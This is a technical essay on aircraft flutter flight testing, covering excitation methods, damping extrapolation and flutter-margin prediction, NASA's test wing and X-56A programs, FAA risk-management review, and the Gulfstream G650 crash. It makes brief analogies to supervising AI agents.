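In the early 1930s, German engineers shook an aircraft on the ground, measured its frequencies, and converted them to a flutter speed with an empirical factor. For wings, the factor ranged from 0.89 to 1.15, so the choice of factor could change the calculated speed by 29 percent. To allow for this, regulations limited aircraft to 75 percent of the calculated speed. Many aircraft could not meet that limit, so their makers instead had to prove them free of flutter by flying them at 1.5 times their level speed.

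Von Schlippe described a safer method that the Junkers aircraft company was developing. He compared flutter to the buckling of a column. A perfectly straight column stays straight until it suddenly buckles. If an engineer loads it slightly off center, it bends a little from the start, then bends faster and faster as the load approaches the buckling load. The engineer can use this bending to estimate the buckling load without breaking the column.

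In flight, a rotating unbalanced weight shakes the aircraft. At each test speed, the crew sweeps the shaker through a range of frequencies and records the largest response. That response is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the damping, so it grows toward infinity as the aircraft nears the flutter speed, where the damping falls to zero.

On the wind tunnel model, the estimate of 24 meters per second matched the speed at which the wing fluttered. In flight, Junkers tried the method on the rudders of a Ju 86, with the shaker in the tail and a thin wire running from a rudder to a recorder in the observer's seat. Without balance weights on the rudders, the curve indicated flutter at a speed where an earlier crew had encountered it by accident. With the weights fitted, the aircraft reached 400 km/h without a continuous rise in the curve. Both results support the method, though the Ju 86 is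 only one aircraft.

Most of the warning comes close to the flutter speed. Suppose that damping falls in a straight line from 0.10 at 200 mph to zero at 300 mph. Compared with the response at 200 mph, the response is only twice as large at 250, but four times as large at 275 and ten times as large at 290. A crew needs a steady shaker and a clear recording to notice the early increase soon enough.

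The shaker's position also matters. When von Schlippe moved it from the front edge of the model wing to the back edge, the test failed because the back edge then led the motion. That timing removes energy, so the shaking worked against the flutter.

Junkers' method worked on several German aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during flight tests. Kehoe says the probable causes were inadequate excitation equipment and unsatisfactory equipment for measuring and recording the response. Von Schlippe had warned about both problems two years earlier, writing that the shaking must be strong enough to overcome friction in the structure and recommending recorders that let the crew watch the amplitude continuously.

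American engineers tried the technique in the 1940s. On the Martin XPBM-1 flying boat, they couldn't control the shaker's frequency precisely enough to hold it at the resonance they wanted to measure. In November 1941, at Wright Field in Ohio, a crew tested a Cessna AT-8 and plotted its response as a multiple of the response at 100 mph. According to Kehoe, the graph shows the aircraft barely escaped destructive flutter. Flight recorders of that decade wrote on photographic paper that had to be developed, so a crew couldn't see the latest point on such a curve before deciding whether to fly faster.

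### When a weak shake clears an unsafe speed

In the 1950s, a crew investigating the stability of a tail fin pulsed the rudder at one speed and saw nothing alarming, but thrusters later set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. Kehoe takes this case from Stringham and Lenk (1958). Their paper, *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques*, reports that flutter below a speed already flown led to a new routine of both pulsing the controls and firing explosive charges during speed build-ups. It also reports that testers could predict flutter from decay rates on one occasion but could not validly extrapolate from them on another.

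An aircraft could fly faster than its flutter speed without noticeable flutter. In simple theory any disturbance grows above that speed, but just past it the growth is slow. If g is −0.005, a 10-hertz vibration takes about 44 cycles, or 4.4 seconds, to double, so a tiny vibration could go unnoticed until the aircraft slows down again. Friction may also hold a hinge still against a small force but let it move under a larger one, so the same structure can be stable after a small disturbance and unstable after a large one. A rudder pulse may also contain too little energy at the flutter frequency to start a noticeable vibration.

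Von Schlippe similarly described crews who often tried every means of starting a wing or tail oscillation and failed. The oscillation would then appear at some particular engine speed or in a particular gust, and would not occur again.

In 1986, flutter tests of the T-400 version of the Transavia PL12, an Australian agricultural aircraft with two tail booms, used control pulses and turbulence to excite vibration. No flutter occurred. On a later flight in rough weather, the rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. Kehoe attributes this to the weather shaking the aircraft harder than the tests had.

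In Goldman's tests of the earlier T-300 version, the pilot dived from about 3,400 to 1,200 meters on two flights, held each of 12 test points, and struck the stick fore and aft and sideways. The aileron blows showed clearly in the recordings, but the elevator blows did not, which Goldman attributed to the long control cables, with their pulleys and right-angle turns. Goldman argued that the random shaking at the elevator was almost as large as the aileron blows and should have started any flutter, and declared the aircraft clear of flutter up to 175 knots.

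That argument relies on the overall size of the shaking, but a mode responds mainly to energy near its own frequency. Goldman's ground test had found 20 vibration frequencies, and only 4 of them were below 10 hertz, which is usually the highest frequency a control pulse can excite. The tests therefore gave weaker evidence about the higher modes than the conclusion suggested. This doesn't prove that the T-300 was unsafe, and the violent oscillation happened to a different version.

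### Turbulence and vanes on the F-16XL

Tests of a modified F-16XL fighter allow a direct comparison between light-to-moderate turbulence and a fixed vane as sources of excitation. The vane had a rotating slotted cylinder on its back edge, which deflected the air alternately up and down in sweeps from 5 to 35 hertz. At Mach 0.9 and 30,000 feet, the vane excited all the structural modes, while turbulence excited only the 8-hertz mode well.

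Turbulence also gave consistently lower damping values than the vane for wing bending. Engineers had seen the same thing on the B-58 bomber in the 1950s, where weak excitation scattered the damping values and made them too low on average. They needed excitation at least three to four times as strong as turbulence provided.

A damping estimate that is too low may stop a test early, but it doesn't put the crew in danger. The danger comes from modes that turbulence barely excites. They may yield no usable damping value, and a team can easily mistake the absence of bad values on a chart for evidence that every mode is well damped. Turbulence has nevertheless helped clear the envelopes of several aircraft, including the X-29A, and Kehoe accepts its use if the team makes sure it has excited the critical mode throughout the envelope.

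Dutch engineers had the same difficulty with the Fokker 50, a twin-engine turboprop. Stick raps and turbulence often fail to give accurate damping for the critical modes, according to a summary in AGARD's *Advanced Aeroservoelastic Testing and Data Analysis* (1995), the proceedings of a NATO research meeting. So the team bought an external exciter. The RANGER 2000, a small training aircraft, also needed one to reach frequencies of 10 to 40 hertz.

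Most small aircraft and sailplanes are still tested with control pulses, because their builders usually can't afford anything else. An FAA *Draft Advisory Circular* for small airplanes warns that simple control impulses by the pilot may not be adequate, and highly recommends a flutter analysis before flight tests. The ASTM standard requires "proper and adequate attempts to induce flutter" across the speed range, as well as a good damping result. A team that reports no flutter therefore has to show how hard it shook the aircraft, and at which frequencies.

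## Predicting the next step, and flutter that comes without warning

After each test point, the engineers have a damping value for every vibration mode they managed to excite. They use the values so far to estimate what will happen at the next step. The simplest way is to plot damping against speed, draw a line through the points and extend it to zero damping.

### Following the damping line

Suppose a crew measures a damping g of 0.10 at 300 knots, 0.08 at 330 and 0.06 at 360. Damping falls by 0.02 every 30 knots, so a straight line through these points reaches the usual minimum of 0.03 at 405 knots and zero at 450. If the next test point is 380 knots, the line gives about 0.047 there. A measured value well below that means damping has begun to fall faster.

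The predicted flutter speed of 450 knots is uncertain because damping measurements are commonly off by 0.01. If the last reading had been 0.05 instead of 0.06, the best straight line through the three points would reach zero damping at 422 knots. If it had been 0.07, the line would reach zero at 497 knots.

More measurements would reduce that error, but they wouldn't help if the damping didn't follow a straight line. The table compares the gradual case with an abrupt one, also with invented numbers.

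| Speed (knots) | Damping, gradual case | Damping, abrupt case |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 330 | 0.080 | 0.099 |
| 360 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| 390 | 0.040 | 0.095 |
| 400 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| 405 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Flutter speed from a line through the first three points | 450 | 3,300 |

In the abrupt case the line reaches zero at 3,300 knots, which means the first three points contain no information about where flutter begins. At 390 knots the aircraft looks better than the aircraft in the gradual case did at 330, but a 20-knot step from there takes it past its flutter speed of 405.

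If a team estimated s, the steepest plausible loss per knot, from the readings up to 390 knots, it would get 0.0001. In the abrupt case, the loss over the next 10 knots is 0.0055 per knot, 55 times as much. An AI agent whose reliability dropped suddenly after a long steady stretch would present the same difficulty.

Kehoe describes two programs in which the damping trend gave adequate warning of flutter. One tested a KC-135 tanker fitted with winglets (small upright surfaces at the wingtips). The pilot pulsed the controls, and as speed rose, two vibration modes at 2.6 and 3.0 hertz began to couple and lose damping. The team stopped when it was no longer safe to continue. Kehoe says the warning was adequate mainly because the damping fell gradually.

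The other was an F-16 carrying missiles, bombs and external fuel tanks. This combination develops a limit cycle oscillation, which stays limited in size, so the crew could safely fly to zero damping. A straight line through the earlier damping values reached zero close to the speed at which the oscillation began. This is better evidence than the KC-135 case, where the crew turned back and nobody learned the true flutter speed. But aircraft that can safely fly to zero damping may not be typical of those that flutter would destroy.

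Kehoe still calls extrapolation to the next test point questionable. He doubts engineers could predict a sudden change between two test points accurately enough, or soon enough, to avoid flutter. The crew would encounter such a change while accelerating between points, which he considers the most critical part of the test.

### Quantities that fall more evenly than damping

Several methods replace damping with some other quantity that also reaches zero, or a known value, at flutter but gets there more predictably. The best known is the flutter margin, which Norman Zimmerman and Jason Weissenburger published in 1964. It uses the frequencies and decay rates of the two modes that combine to produce flutter:

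F = [(ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + (β₂² − β₁²)/2]²
  + 4β₁β₂ × [(ω₂² + ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₁ + β₂)/2)²]
  − [((β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁)) × (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₁ + β₂)/2)²]²

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the two frequencies in radians per second (2π times the value in hertz), and β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the two vibrations die away. At flutter, one of the decay rates reaches zero, so the middle line becomes zero and the other two cancel, which makes F zero.

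F is easier to extrapolate than damping because it depends on the coefficients of the polynomial that describes the wing's motion, while frequencies and decay rates are the polynomial's roots. The coefficients change smoothly as dynamic pressure rises, but the roots can change suddenly. For example, if a number falls evenly through 1.00, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0, its square root goes 1.00, 0.87, 0.71, 0.50 and 0, losing half its starting value in the last step. Extrapolating the square root would badly overestimate how far away zero was, while extrapolating the number itself would get it right.

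Zimmerman and Weissenburger derived F from a stability test on the coefficients. Under the assumptions of their theory, it follows a simple curve in dynamic pressure q:

F = f₀ + f₁q + f₂q²

Three good test points are enough to fix f₀, f₁ and f₂, and the engineers solve for the q at which F is zero.

F can also fall while damping stays constant. For two modes at 6.4 and 12.7 hertz (40 and 80 radians per second), both with a decay rate of 1 per second, F is about 5.8 million. If the frequencies move to 8.0 and 11.1 hertz (50 and 70 radians per second) and the decay rates don't change, F drops to about 1.5 million. A chart of decay rates would not show this loss of three quarters of the margin.

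The theory assumes two modes, although other researchers have extended it to one and three. It also needs accurate frequencies and decay rates, which are hard to measure when the crew can't shake the structure strongly. *Global Description of Flutter Dynamics via Koopman Theory* (2025) avoided that difficulty by testing the margin on clean simulated data from a vibrating skin panel. The panel's damping changed rapidly near the boundary, which makes data from far below it a poor guide. The margin predicted flutter with an error of about 0.2 percent.

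The envelope function method doesn't require calculating damping. After a sharp tap, the engineers draw the smooth outline that encloses the vibration and find its center in time, much as they would find a shape's center of gravity. A strongly damped vibration dies out quickly, so its center is near the start of the recording. At flutter the vibration neither grows nor dies out, so the outline is flat and its center is halfway through. In a 2-second recording, a vibration with a decay rate of 2 per second has its center at 0.46 seconds, and at flutter the center is at 1 second. The engineers usually plot the inverse of this time against speed, fit a curve, and look for the speed at which it reaches the flutter value. However, the outline also depends on the size and shape of the pilot's tap, which vary.

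A third method, the autoregressive moving-average model, uses the aircraft's response to turbulence. Engineers fit an equation that gives each sensor reading as a weighted sum of the previous few, plus random noise. The weights determine whether a disturbance would grow or fade, and engineers can combine them into another margin that reaches zero at flutter. The method's weakness is that turbulence often barely excites some modes.

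### Adding a model to the flight data

All these methods use only flight data, not the model that the engineers built before the first flight. The flutterometer, which Rick Lind and Marty Brenner developed at NASA, uses both. Lind later compared it with the other methods while at the University of Florida.

At each test point, the flutterometer compares how strongly the real structure and the model respond to shaking at each frequency. The two never match exactly, so the program lets the model's stiffness, damping and air forces vary just enough for the range of possible models to include the measured response. It then searches for the lowest speed at which any model in that range becomes unstable. The program can find this worst-case speed after a single good test point because it doesn't have to fit a curve through several.

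Planners also vary the model's inputs before the first flight, but here they use measurements to estimate the size of the errors. Those measurements can reveal only errors that show up at the speeds already flown.

Recent studies give some idea of how large model errors can be. *Data-Driven Flutter Suppression via HODMD, DMDc and Constrained MPC* (2026) calculated the flutter speed of a simulated wing. A simplified theory, which treats the air forces as adjusting instantly to the wing's motion, gave 30.1 meters per second, 34 percent below the 45.4 given by the fuller theory. An error in that direction would slow a test team down but wouldn't endanger the crew.

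Dessena, Pontillo and colleagues (2025), in *Damping Identification Sensitivity in Flutter Speed Estimation*, looked at a smaller source of error. They used three computer methods to extract frequencies and damping from ground vibration data for a flexible model wing about 1.4 meters long, then calculated a flutter speed from each set of results. Two of the methods gave speeds within 3 and 5 percent of the third, which served as the benchmark. On a wing that flutters at 450 knots, 5 percent is about 23 knots, or roughly two of the usual 10-knot steps. The benchmark was itself a calculation, so the study doesn't show how close any of the methods came to a real flutter speed.

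Even a detailed simulation can predict that a wing is stable when it would flutter. Méndez (2026), in *Physics-constrained identification of near-flutter aeroelastic damping from finite records*, simulated a wing section at Mach 0.85 just above its flutter speed. The vibration died away when the simulation used 50 time steps per vibration cycle, but grew when it used 100 or 200. The frequency in the coarse simulation was only about 0.3 percent off, so checking the frequency alone would not have revealed the error.

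### The wing that NASA flew to flutter

Test crews rarely find out whether a flutter prediction was right, because they stop before they reach the boundary. In 2001, NASA flew a small wing until it broke, so engineers could compare the predictions with the actual boundary. *A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer* (Lind, Voracek and colleagues, 2002) describes the experiment.

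The Aerostructures Test Wing was 18 inches long and weighed 2.66 pounds, with a thin boom along its tip. An F-15 fighter carried it on a fixture under the fuselage. The builders used fiberglass, foam and carbon fiber, with no large metal parts, so that fragments couldn't damage the fighter. They chose the wing's mass and stiffness so that it would flutter near Mach 0.80 at 10,000 feet, well within the F-15's limits. Six patches of piezoelectric material, which changes length under voltage, shook the wing.

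In the ground test, the wing's natural frequencies were 14.05 hertz in bending and 22.38 hertz in twisting. The first computer model couldn't match the measured frequencies and mode shapes at the same time, and minor changes in mass produced extremely large changes in its predicted flutter speed. The team replaced it with a model that used the frequencies and mode shapes measured in the ground test.

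The crew flew 21 test points on four flights, in order of rising dynamic pressure. At each point they held steady for 30 seconds to record the response to turbulence, then ran a 60-second sweep. Only 15 points gave a usable damping value for the bending mode, which eventually fluttered.

On the first flight, up to 274 knots of equivalent airspeed, the damping trend gave no reasonable flutter speed, while the flutterometer immediately predicted 405 knots. On the second flight, the damping predictions scattered widely until the crew passed 350 knots, where the bending mode began to lose damping. After the third flight, which reached 438 knots, the damping trend predicted flutter at about 460 knots. After the fourth flight's single test point, at 445 knots, it predicted 470. The flutterometer still predicted 405, which the crew had already exceeded by about 40 knots.

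The wing fluttered at about 460 knots. The last prediction from the damping trend was only 10 knots too high, but that is the dangerous direction, and the trend had shown no warning for the first three quarters of the speed range. The frequencies didn't help either, because they came together only very close to the flutter speed, if at all. Lind and colleagues found that different ways of drawing the damping curve changed the predicted flutter speed by up to 30 knots.

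Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, applied all five methods to the same flights. In one analysis he used data from one Mach number at a time, taken at three altitudes, which is the situation the methods were designed for. The table shows some of the predicted flutter speeds in feet per second.

| Method | Mach 0.55 | Mach 0.70 | Mach 0.75 | Mach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
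| Damping extrapolation | 664 | 780 | no valid speed | 882 |
| Flutter margin | no valid speed | no valid speed | 843 | 870 |
| Envelope function | 732 | no valid speed | 837 | 884 |
| Autoregressive model | 591 | 751 | 806 | 886 |
| Flutterometer | 652 | 782 | 821 | 852 |
| Reference value | 660 | 791 | 832 | 871 |

"No valid speed" means that the fitted curve gave a negative or imaginary number. The four methods that rely on flight data alone needed three good points to fit a curve, and at low Mach numbers there were at most two. At Mach 0.80 all five methods came within about 2 percent. The flutter margin method's prediction was 1 foot per second low, and those of the other three data-based methods were slightly high.

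The flutterometer looks best in the table because it always gives an answer and always errs on the safe side, but its close agreement at low Mach numbers is weak evidence. The wing only fluttered near Mach 0.80. Lind took the reference values for the other Mach numbers from the model and from assumptions about the wing's behavior, and the flutterometer also uses a model of the wing. During the flights, when the team had to combine data from different Mach numbers, the flutterometer's prediction was 12 percent low.

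The predicted flutter speed stayed low because the team had set up the program to keep allowing for any error it found in the model at every later test point, without ever correcting the model. After the flights, the team wrote a version that filtered the data and corrected the model, and its predictions came within 10 knots of the true flutter speed from any test point. The team already knew that speed when it wrote this version, so the result is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

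Lind recommends starting with the flutterometer, which gives a cautious estimate while the flight data are still uninformative, and relying more on the data-based methods as the aircraft approaches the estimated speed. This fits the test wing, where the damping trend became useful at about 350 knots, before the crew reached the flutterometer's estimate of 405 knots. On another wing, the damping might not begin to fall until after the crew had passed the cautious estimate, which would leave them with no reliable method for the last steps.

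Flutter can leave little time to react. At the end of the last flight, the F-15 was accelerating slowly from Mach 0.825. According to NASA's magazine Tech Briefs, the wing went from stable to unstable within 5 seconds, before the aircraft had gained even Mach 0.005 (under 3 knots). The wing broke about 2 seconds after flutter began. The control room knew flutter was close and called for the pilot to abort as soon as it appeared, but the call itself took about 2 seconds.

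Better measurement would not easily have closed that gap. Méndez calculated how long a recording has to be before an engineer can tell with 95 percent confidence whether a vibration is growing or dying. For a wing about 0.2 percent away from its flutter speed, and a signal ten times as strong as the noise, the recording has to last 30 cycles, or 3 seconds for a 10-hertz vibration. If the engineer already knows how frequency and damping change together for that structure, 15 cycles are enough, because frequency is much easier to measure. Méndez checked this only on simulated recordings, and warns that assuming the wrong relation can reverse the answer.

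### Flutter speeds that dip near the speed of sound

A damping trend can also fail when the Mach number changes. In the transonic range, the flutter speed of many wings falls as shock waves form and then rises again, a pattern called the transonic dip. A trend measured at Mach 0.7 may therefore be a poor guide to damping at Mach 0.85. *Energy Transfer Mechanisms in Wake-Modulated Transonic Flutter* (2026) adds that stores under the wing can lower the flutter speed further, and that researchers don't yet understand how the airflow around the stores does this.

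The flutter boundary may even fold back on itself. *How the elastic axis folds the transonic flutter boundary* (2026) mapped the boundary for a simulated wing section. The flutter speed was lowest at about Mach 0.85 to 0.88, and the section became stable again at slightly higher Mach numbers. A crew that raises Mach number at constant dynamic pressure could therefore fly into flutter even though every earlier test point was well damped.

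The simulations located this boundary efficiently because a program chose each new case where its prediction was least certain. Of the 64 cases it chose, 25 lay close to the final boundary, compared with 3 of the 16 it started with. A flight test team can't copy this procedure, because it runs cases on both sides of the boundary and a crew has to stay on the safe side. But engineers can run it in simulation before the flights to find where the dip is likely to be, and plan smaller steps in Mach number there.

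### When a gust starts flutter that small pulses miss

The predictions so far assume a single flutter speed, below which every vibration dies away. But in a structure with a sticking hinge, a large disturbance may start a vibration that persists at a speed where a small one would die away. The same can happen when stiffness, damping or the air forces depend on how far the structure moves. Engineers call this subcritical instability because it occurs below the speed at which small vibrations begin to grow.

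A simple equation shows how it works. Let A be the size of the vibration at the wingtip in centimeters, and suppose that it grows at the rate

r = −d + 2A² − A⁴

per second, where d is the decay rate of a very small vibration. The numbers are invented. If d is 0.5, r is negative for any vibration smaller than 0.54 cm, so a small pulse dies away. Between 0.54 and 1.31 cm, r is positive, so the vibration grows until it reaches 1.31 cm and stays there. On a real wing that final size could be harmless, or it could be large enough to break the structure.

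As the aircraft flies faster, d falls and the threshold shrinks. At d = 0.1 a vibration of 0.23 cm is enough. A crew using pulses of 0.1 cm would measure a healthy, slowly falling decay rate at both speeds, and would get the same readings from a wing with no threshold. Smaller steps in speed don't help, because the crew still wouldn't know how the wing responds to larger disturbances.

Slowing down doesn't end the vibration at once, either. In the example, a wing already vibrating at the larger size keeps vibrating until d exceeds 1, which happens at a speed well below the one at which the gust started the vibration. A pilot who responds to a knock-it-off call by slowing down a little may find that the vibration continues.

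There is some evidence that real structures behave like this. *Modeling Nonlinear Dynamics from Videos* (2024) fitted a model to video of a fluttering tailplane. In the model, vibrations below a threshold size died away, and those above it settled at a larger, steady size. The Transavia T-400's violent oscillation in rough weather would fit this pattern, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the test pulses were too weak. We can't tell from Kehoe's account which is right.

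Turbulence near the flutter speed makes the distinction even harder. *P-Bifurcations in Stochastic Flutter Model Under Turbulence* (2025) reports simulations in which realistic turbulence caused only small disturbances well below the flutter speed, but intermittent bursts of oscillation as the wing approached it. These bursts could come from a threshold, but an ordinary lightly damped wing also responds strongly to gusts. A crew that sees them should stop in either case.

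A team can look for a threshold by increasing the size of the pulses at each speed before going faster, so that it builds up the disturbance as well as the speed. This takes more flight time, and the pulse that finds the threshold also starts the vibration. Researchers are looking for ways to get a warning without starting it. *Early warning signals for primary and secondary bifurcation to oscillatory instabilities* (2026) proposes a measure meant to warn of oscillations that begin smoothly and of small oscillations that later jump to large ones. The measure is for oscillating systems in general, so a test team would have to show that it works on recordings as short and noisy as those from a flutter flight.

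### Flying past the flutter speed with the X-56A

In 2018 and 2019, NASA deliberately flew an aircraft beyond its flutter speed and brought it back. The X-56A is a remotely piloted flying wing with a 28-foot span and a maximum takeoff weight of 525 pounds. Its designers made the wings so flexible that the aircraft would flutter within its speed range, so that engineers could test whether the flight controls could suppress the vibration. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes how NASA did it.

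The flutter involved the whole aircraft. When the center body pitched up, the wings bent up with it, and as speed rose the two motions approached the same frequency. The computer model, which tracked 325 quantities, had predicted this combination before the flights.

The team raised speed in 10-knot steps until it was within 10 knots of the estimated flutter speed, and then in 5-knot steps. At each new speed it worked through the tests in a fixed order:

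1. The control surfaces near the wingtips gave a quarter-second jolt of 1 to 1.5 degrees. Engineers in the control room estimated the damping from the response, and testing continued only if the damping ratio ζ was above 0.04.
2. The pilot checked that the aircraft was controllable, by capturing chosen climb or descent angles of up to 10 degrees and bank angles of up to 45 degrees.
3. The control system added small test signals at many frequencies. After the flight, engineers worked out how much the controls could change before the aircraft became unstable.
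4. The team moved the control surfaces in overlapping patterns to update its model of the aircraft, and recalculated the flutter margin.

The opening test used the damping of the aircraft with its control system working, so the team could go on past the speed at which the wings alone would flutter. A ζ of 0.04 equals a g of 0.08, well above the military minimum g of 0.03. In the third test, the aircraft had to remain stable if the controls responded about 40 percent more strongly than intended, or about a twelfth of a cycle late. The team also estimated these margins for the next speed, and retuned the control system before going on if either the current or the expected values were too small.

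The flutter margin prediction was far off when the team had only low-speed data, but it became more accurate as the aircraft flew faster, as it had on NASA's test wing. When the aircraft was 10 knots from flutter, the prediction was within 1 knot. Over 31 flights the team expanded the envelope from 60 to 120 knots and found that flutter began between 111 and 114 knots, depending on the fuel load.

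To confirm that the controls were suppressing flutter, the team briefly switched them off. The outer control surfaces gave a jolt, then all the surfaces froze while the engineers watched the vibration. This was the riskiest part of the program, and the team used a build-up here too. The first freezes were below the flutter speed and lasted one cycle, and the team gradually lengthened them to three or four. About 2 knots past the flutter speed, the third uncontrolled cycle was approaching the test limits, so the team stopped increasing speed for these tests. At 120 knots the aircraft depended completely on its controls.

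The controls also produced a small vibration. The actuators that move the surfaces don't respond to very small commands, so near and beyond the flutter speed the aircraft was effectively uncontrolled until the vibration grew large enough to make them move. The aircraft then stayed in a small, steady oscillation, which was one of the team's clearest signs that it was near or past flutter.

The flutter margin formula works only below the flutter speed, so the team couldn't use it to judge how quickly the same vibration would worsen above that speed. The team did use it to estimate the speed at which wing bending would combine with wing twisting in a second kind of flutter, and got 138 to 144 knots. The aircraft could have reached those speeds in a dive, but the program stopped at 120 knots.

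The X-56A program needed a good model, a control system that the engineers could retune between flights, an uncrewed aircraft, and a spare. Lockheed Martin had built two aircraft and flown the first successfully with stiff wings, but lost it on its first takeoff with the flexible wings. The X-56A takes off at about 65 knots, far below the speed at which the second aircraft later fluttered, so the loss came before a build-up in speed could begin.

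## Reviewing the data and deciding whether to go on

A threshold like the X-56A team's minimum damping makes a gate easy to apply, but it covers only the danger it measures, so test teams add a wider review that starts before takeoff. In US certification testing, this review follows the FAA order on flight test risk management. Addison Tower, the safety officer of the FAA's flight test program, said in a 2024 talk that the agency first published the order in the late 1990s, after one of its flight test engineers died in 1996 while testing a Piper Pawnee, an agricultural aircraft. An audience member who had helped write the order replied that the work had begun before the accident, while people were still arguing over whether the FAA needed one.

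### Before the flight

The team begins with the test technique and lists what could go wrong. For each hazard it asks what might cause it, and then what might cause that, until it runs out of causes. It then estimates how likely the hazard is and how bad the result would be, and combines the two into a risk level. One of the FAA's sample forms uses this grid:

| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
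|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (death of crew or loss of aircraft) | Avoid | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Hazardous (serious injury or significant damage) | Avoid | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Major (slight injury or minor damage) | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Minor | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| No safety effect | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A team may not fly a test in the "avoid" category unless it finds a way to make the hazard less likely or less harmful.

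The risk level determines who may approve the plan. For a low-risk test, the project's own pilot or flight test engineer can sign. A medium-risk test needs approval from a flight safety officer, or from another test pilot or engineer who didn't help develop the plan. A high-risk test needs approval from a manager of a flight test section, and if that manager is flying the test, a different manager has to sign. Medium-risk and high-risk plans normally also go to a safety review board, a meeting chaired by the person who will approve the risk. The FAA recommends including people from outside the project because, in its experience, they notice hazards that the project team has overlooked.

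This rating leaves out mitigations because the people who propose them also judge how well they will work. If approval depended on the rating after mitigation, a confident team could reduce the supervision it receives by writing a few build-up steps into its plan. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's 2025 talk *Update on FAA Order 4040.26 Aircraft Cert Service Flight Test Risk Management*, the FAA's speaker acknowledged that some organizations use the rating after mitigation and asked them to explain why. A developer deciding how much an AI agent may do alone would also be tempted to justify less supervision by proposing mitigations.

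The grid's weak point is its estimate of probability, which the FAA calls subjective. A hazard that would kill the crew counts as low risk if the team believes it is improbable, and the project pilot may then approve the test. If the engineers have the wrong stall angle, they will probably also have the wrong probability of a stall. The FAA provides a partial check by listing typical tests at each risk level, such as spins and flight beyond VMO/MMO for high risk and measurements of climb performance for low risk. A team can depart from the list but should have a reason.

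The team also writes down its predictions, the tolerances on speed and altitude, and the limits the crew must not pass. It agrees on the knock-it-off criteria, who will watch which quantity, and who will make the call. Written predictions help because people can easily explain almost any result after seeing it. Suppose a team expects a damping g between 0.05 and 0.07 at the next point and measures 0.04. That is above the military minimum of 0.03, so a team checking only the minimum would pass it. But the result is outside the written range, and in flutter testing that mismatch is reason enough to halt.

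For build-up tests, the FAA wants technically qualified people to evaluate the data and plan what follows. It says to allow "adequate time to evaluate the build-up test points prior to continuing tests" but doesn't specify how long. Engineers can estimate damping in the control room within minutes, but the X-56A team worked out its control margins only after each flight. The next step should therefore wait until every analysis that bears on it is finished.

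Test days rarely go as planned, because of weather or aircraft availability. The crew may change test points between flights or in the air, but only if the change stays within the approved risk plan and doesn't increase the risk, and every crew member agrees. The FAA warns against changes that compromise the build-up.

### After the flight

The FAA's briefing guide includes these questions for the team after landing:

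- Did the crew fly every test point satisfactorily and gather the required data?
- Did the aircraft approach or exceed any limit, and does it need an inspection as a result?
- Was the build-up adequate?
- Was the risk level accurate?
- Does the crew need to repeat anything?
- Which events raised questions that nobody ever adequately answered?

Planning the next flight is the last item on the guide, after the discussion of results and lessons learned.

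The question about limits covers approaching a limit as well as exceeding it, because a crew that comes close to a limit it expected to stay far from has learned that a prediction was wrong. The question about build-up is separate because a step can end safely and still have been too large. Suppose the team expected damping to fall from 0.06 to 0.05 over a step, and it fell to 0.035. The aircraft passed, but damping fell two and a half times as much as planned, so the next step should be smaller or wait for an explanation.

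If it becomes clear at any point that the team underestimated the risk, the crew has to stop that test. The team must reassess the risk before flying it again, and may need to repeat the formal review. Anyone in the air or ground crew can also stop a test they feel is too risky.

The FAA asks teams to report "safety significant events", which include accidents and anything unexpected that could have developed into an unsafe condition. A team that recovers from a scare therefore has something to report even if the aircraft wasn't damaged. A review gate works poorly if people treat a good recovery as proof that the test was safe, as a crash at Roswell, New Mexico, showed ten years before the current version of the FAA's order.

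### Two unexplained rolls and the Gulfstream G650

On April 2, 2011, a prototype of the Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a takeoff test at Roswell, killing both pilots and both flight test engineers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, published its report in 2012.

The crew was measuring how the aircraft performed if an engine failed during takeoff. They accelerated, pulled the right engine back to idle, and continued the takeoff on the other. The aircraft was supposed to reach 35 feet at V2, the takeoff safety speed. A low V2 lets an aircraft use a shorter runway. Gulfstream had calculated V2 values that were too low, and in test after test the aircraft was flying faster than V2 by the time it reached 35 feet.

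The team treated the misses mainly as a problem of pilot technique, thinking that if the pilot raised the nose sooner or more briskly, the aircraft would climb before it had accelerated past V2. The NTSB described the team's attempts to reach the target speeds as persistent and increasingly aggressive.

Flying 5 percent slower with the same lift requires a lift coefficient about 11 percent higher, and so a larger angle of attack. A wing that needed 10 degrees at the higher speed would need roughly 11 at the lower one. The team was therefore raising angle of attack in steps, near the ground, without planning the increases as a build-up.

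Gulfstream also overestimated the stall angle near the ground. A wing close to the ground produces more lift at a given angle of attack than at altitude, but it stalls at a smaller angle. Engineers can estimate the smaller angle by assuming that the maximum lift stays the same. The NTSB warned that the maximum lift may be lower near the ground. With invented numbers, suppose that a wing at altitude gains 0.10 of lift coefficient per degree and stalls at a coefficient of 1.5, which it reaches at 15 degrees. Near the ground it gains 0.11 per degree. If it still stalls at 1.5, the stall angle is 13.6 degrees, but if it stalls at 1.35, the angle is 12.3. In the second case, a pilot at 11.1 degrees would have a margin of 1.2 degrees, while engineers who had assumed the first would believe it was 2.5.

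The G650's stall warning depended on the same kind of estimate and shared the prediction's error. Its stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when a stall is near, was set to a higher angle of attack than the one at which the wing stalled near the ground, so it didn't warn the crew in time. The right outer wing stalled first and the aircraft rolled to the right. The wingtip hit the runway, and the aircraft slid off the side, struck a concrete structure and burned.

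Before the crash, a G650 had twice rolled without a command from the pilot during takeoff tests, in November 2010 and March 2011, and the crews had recovered. Gulfstream attributed the first roll to the pilot raising the nose too far. The company determined only after the crash that both rolls were stalls of the right outer wing, at a smaller angle of attack than it had predicted. The NTSB concluded that an in-depth analysis soon after the two rolls could have revealed the error before the crash.

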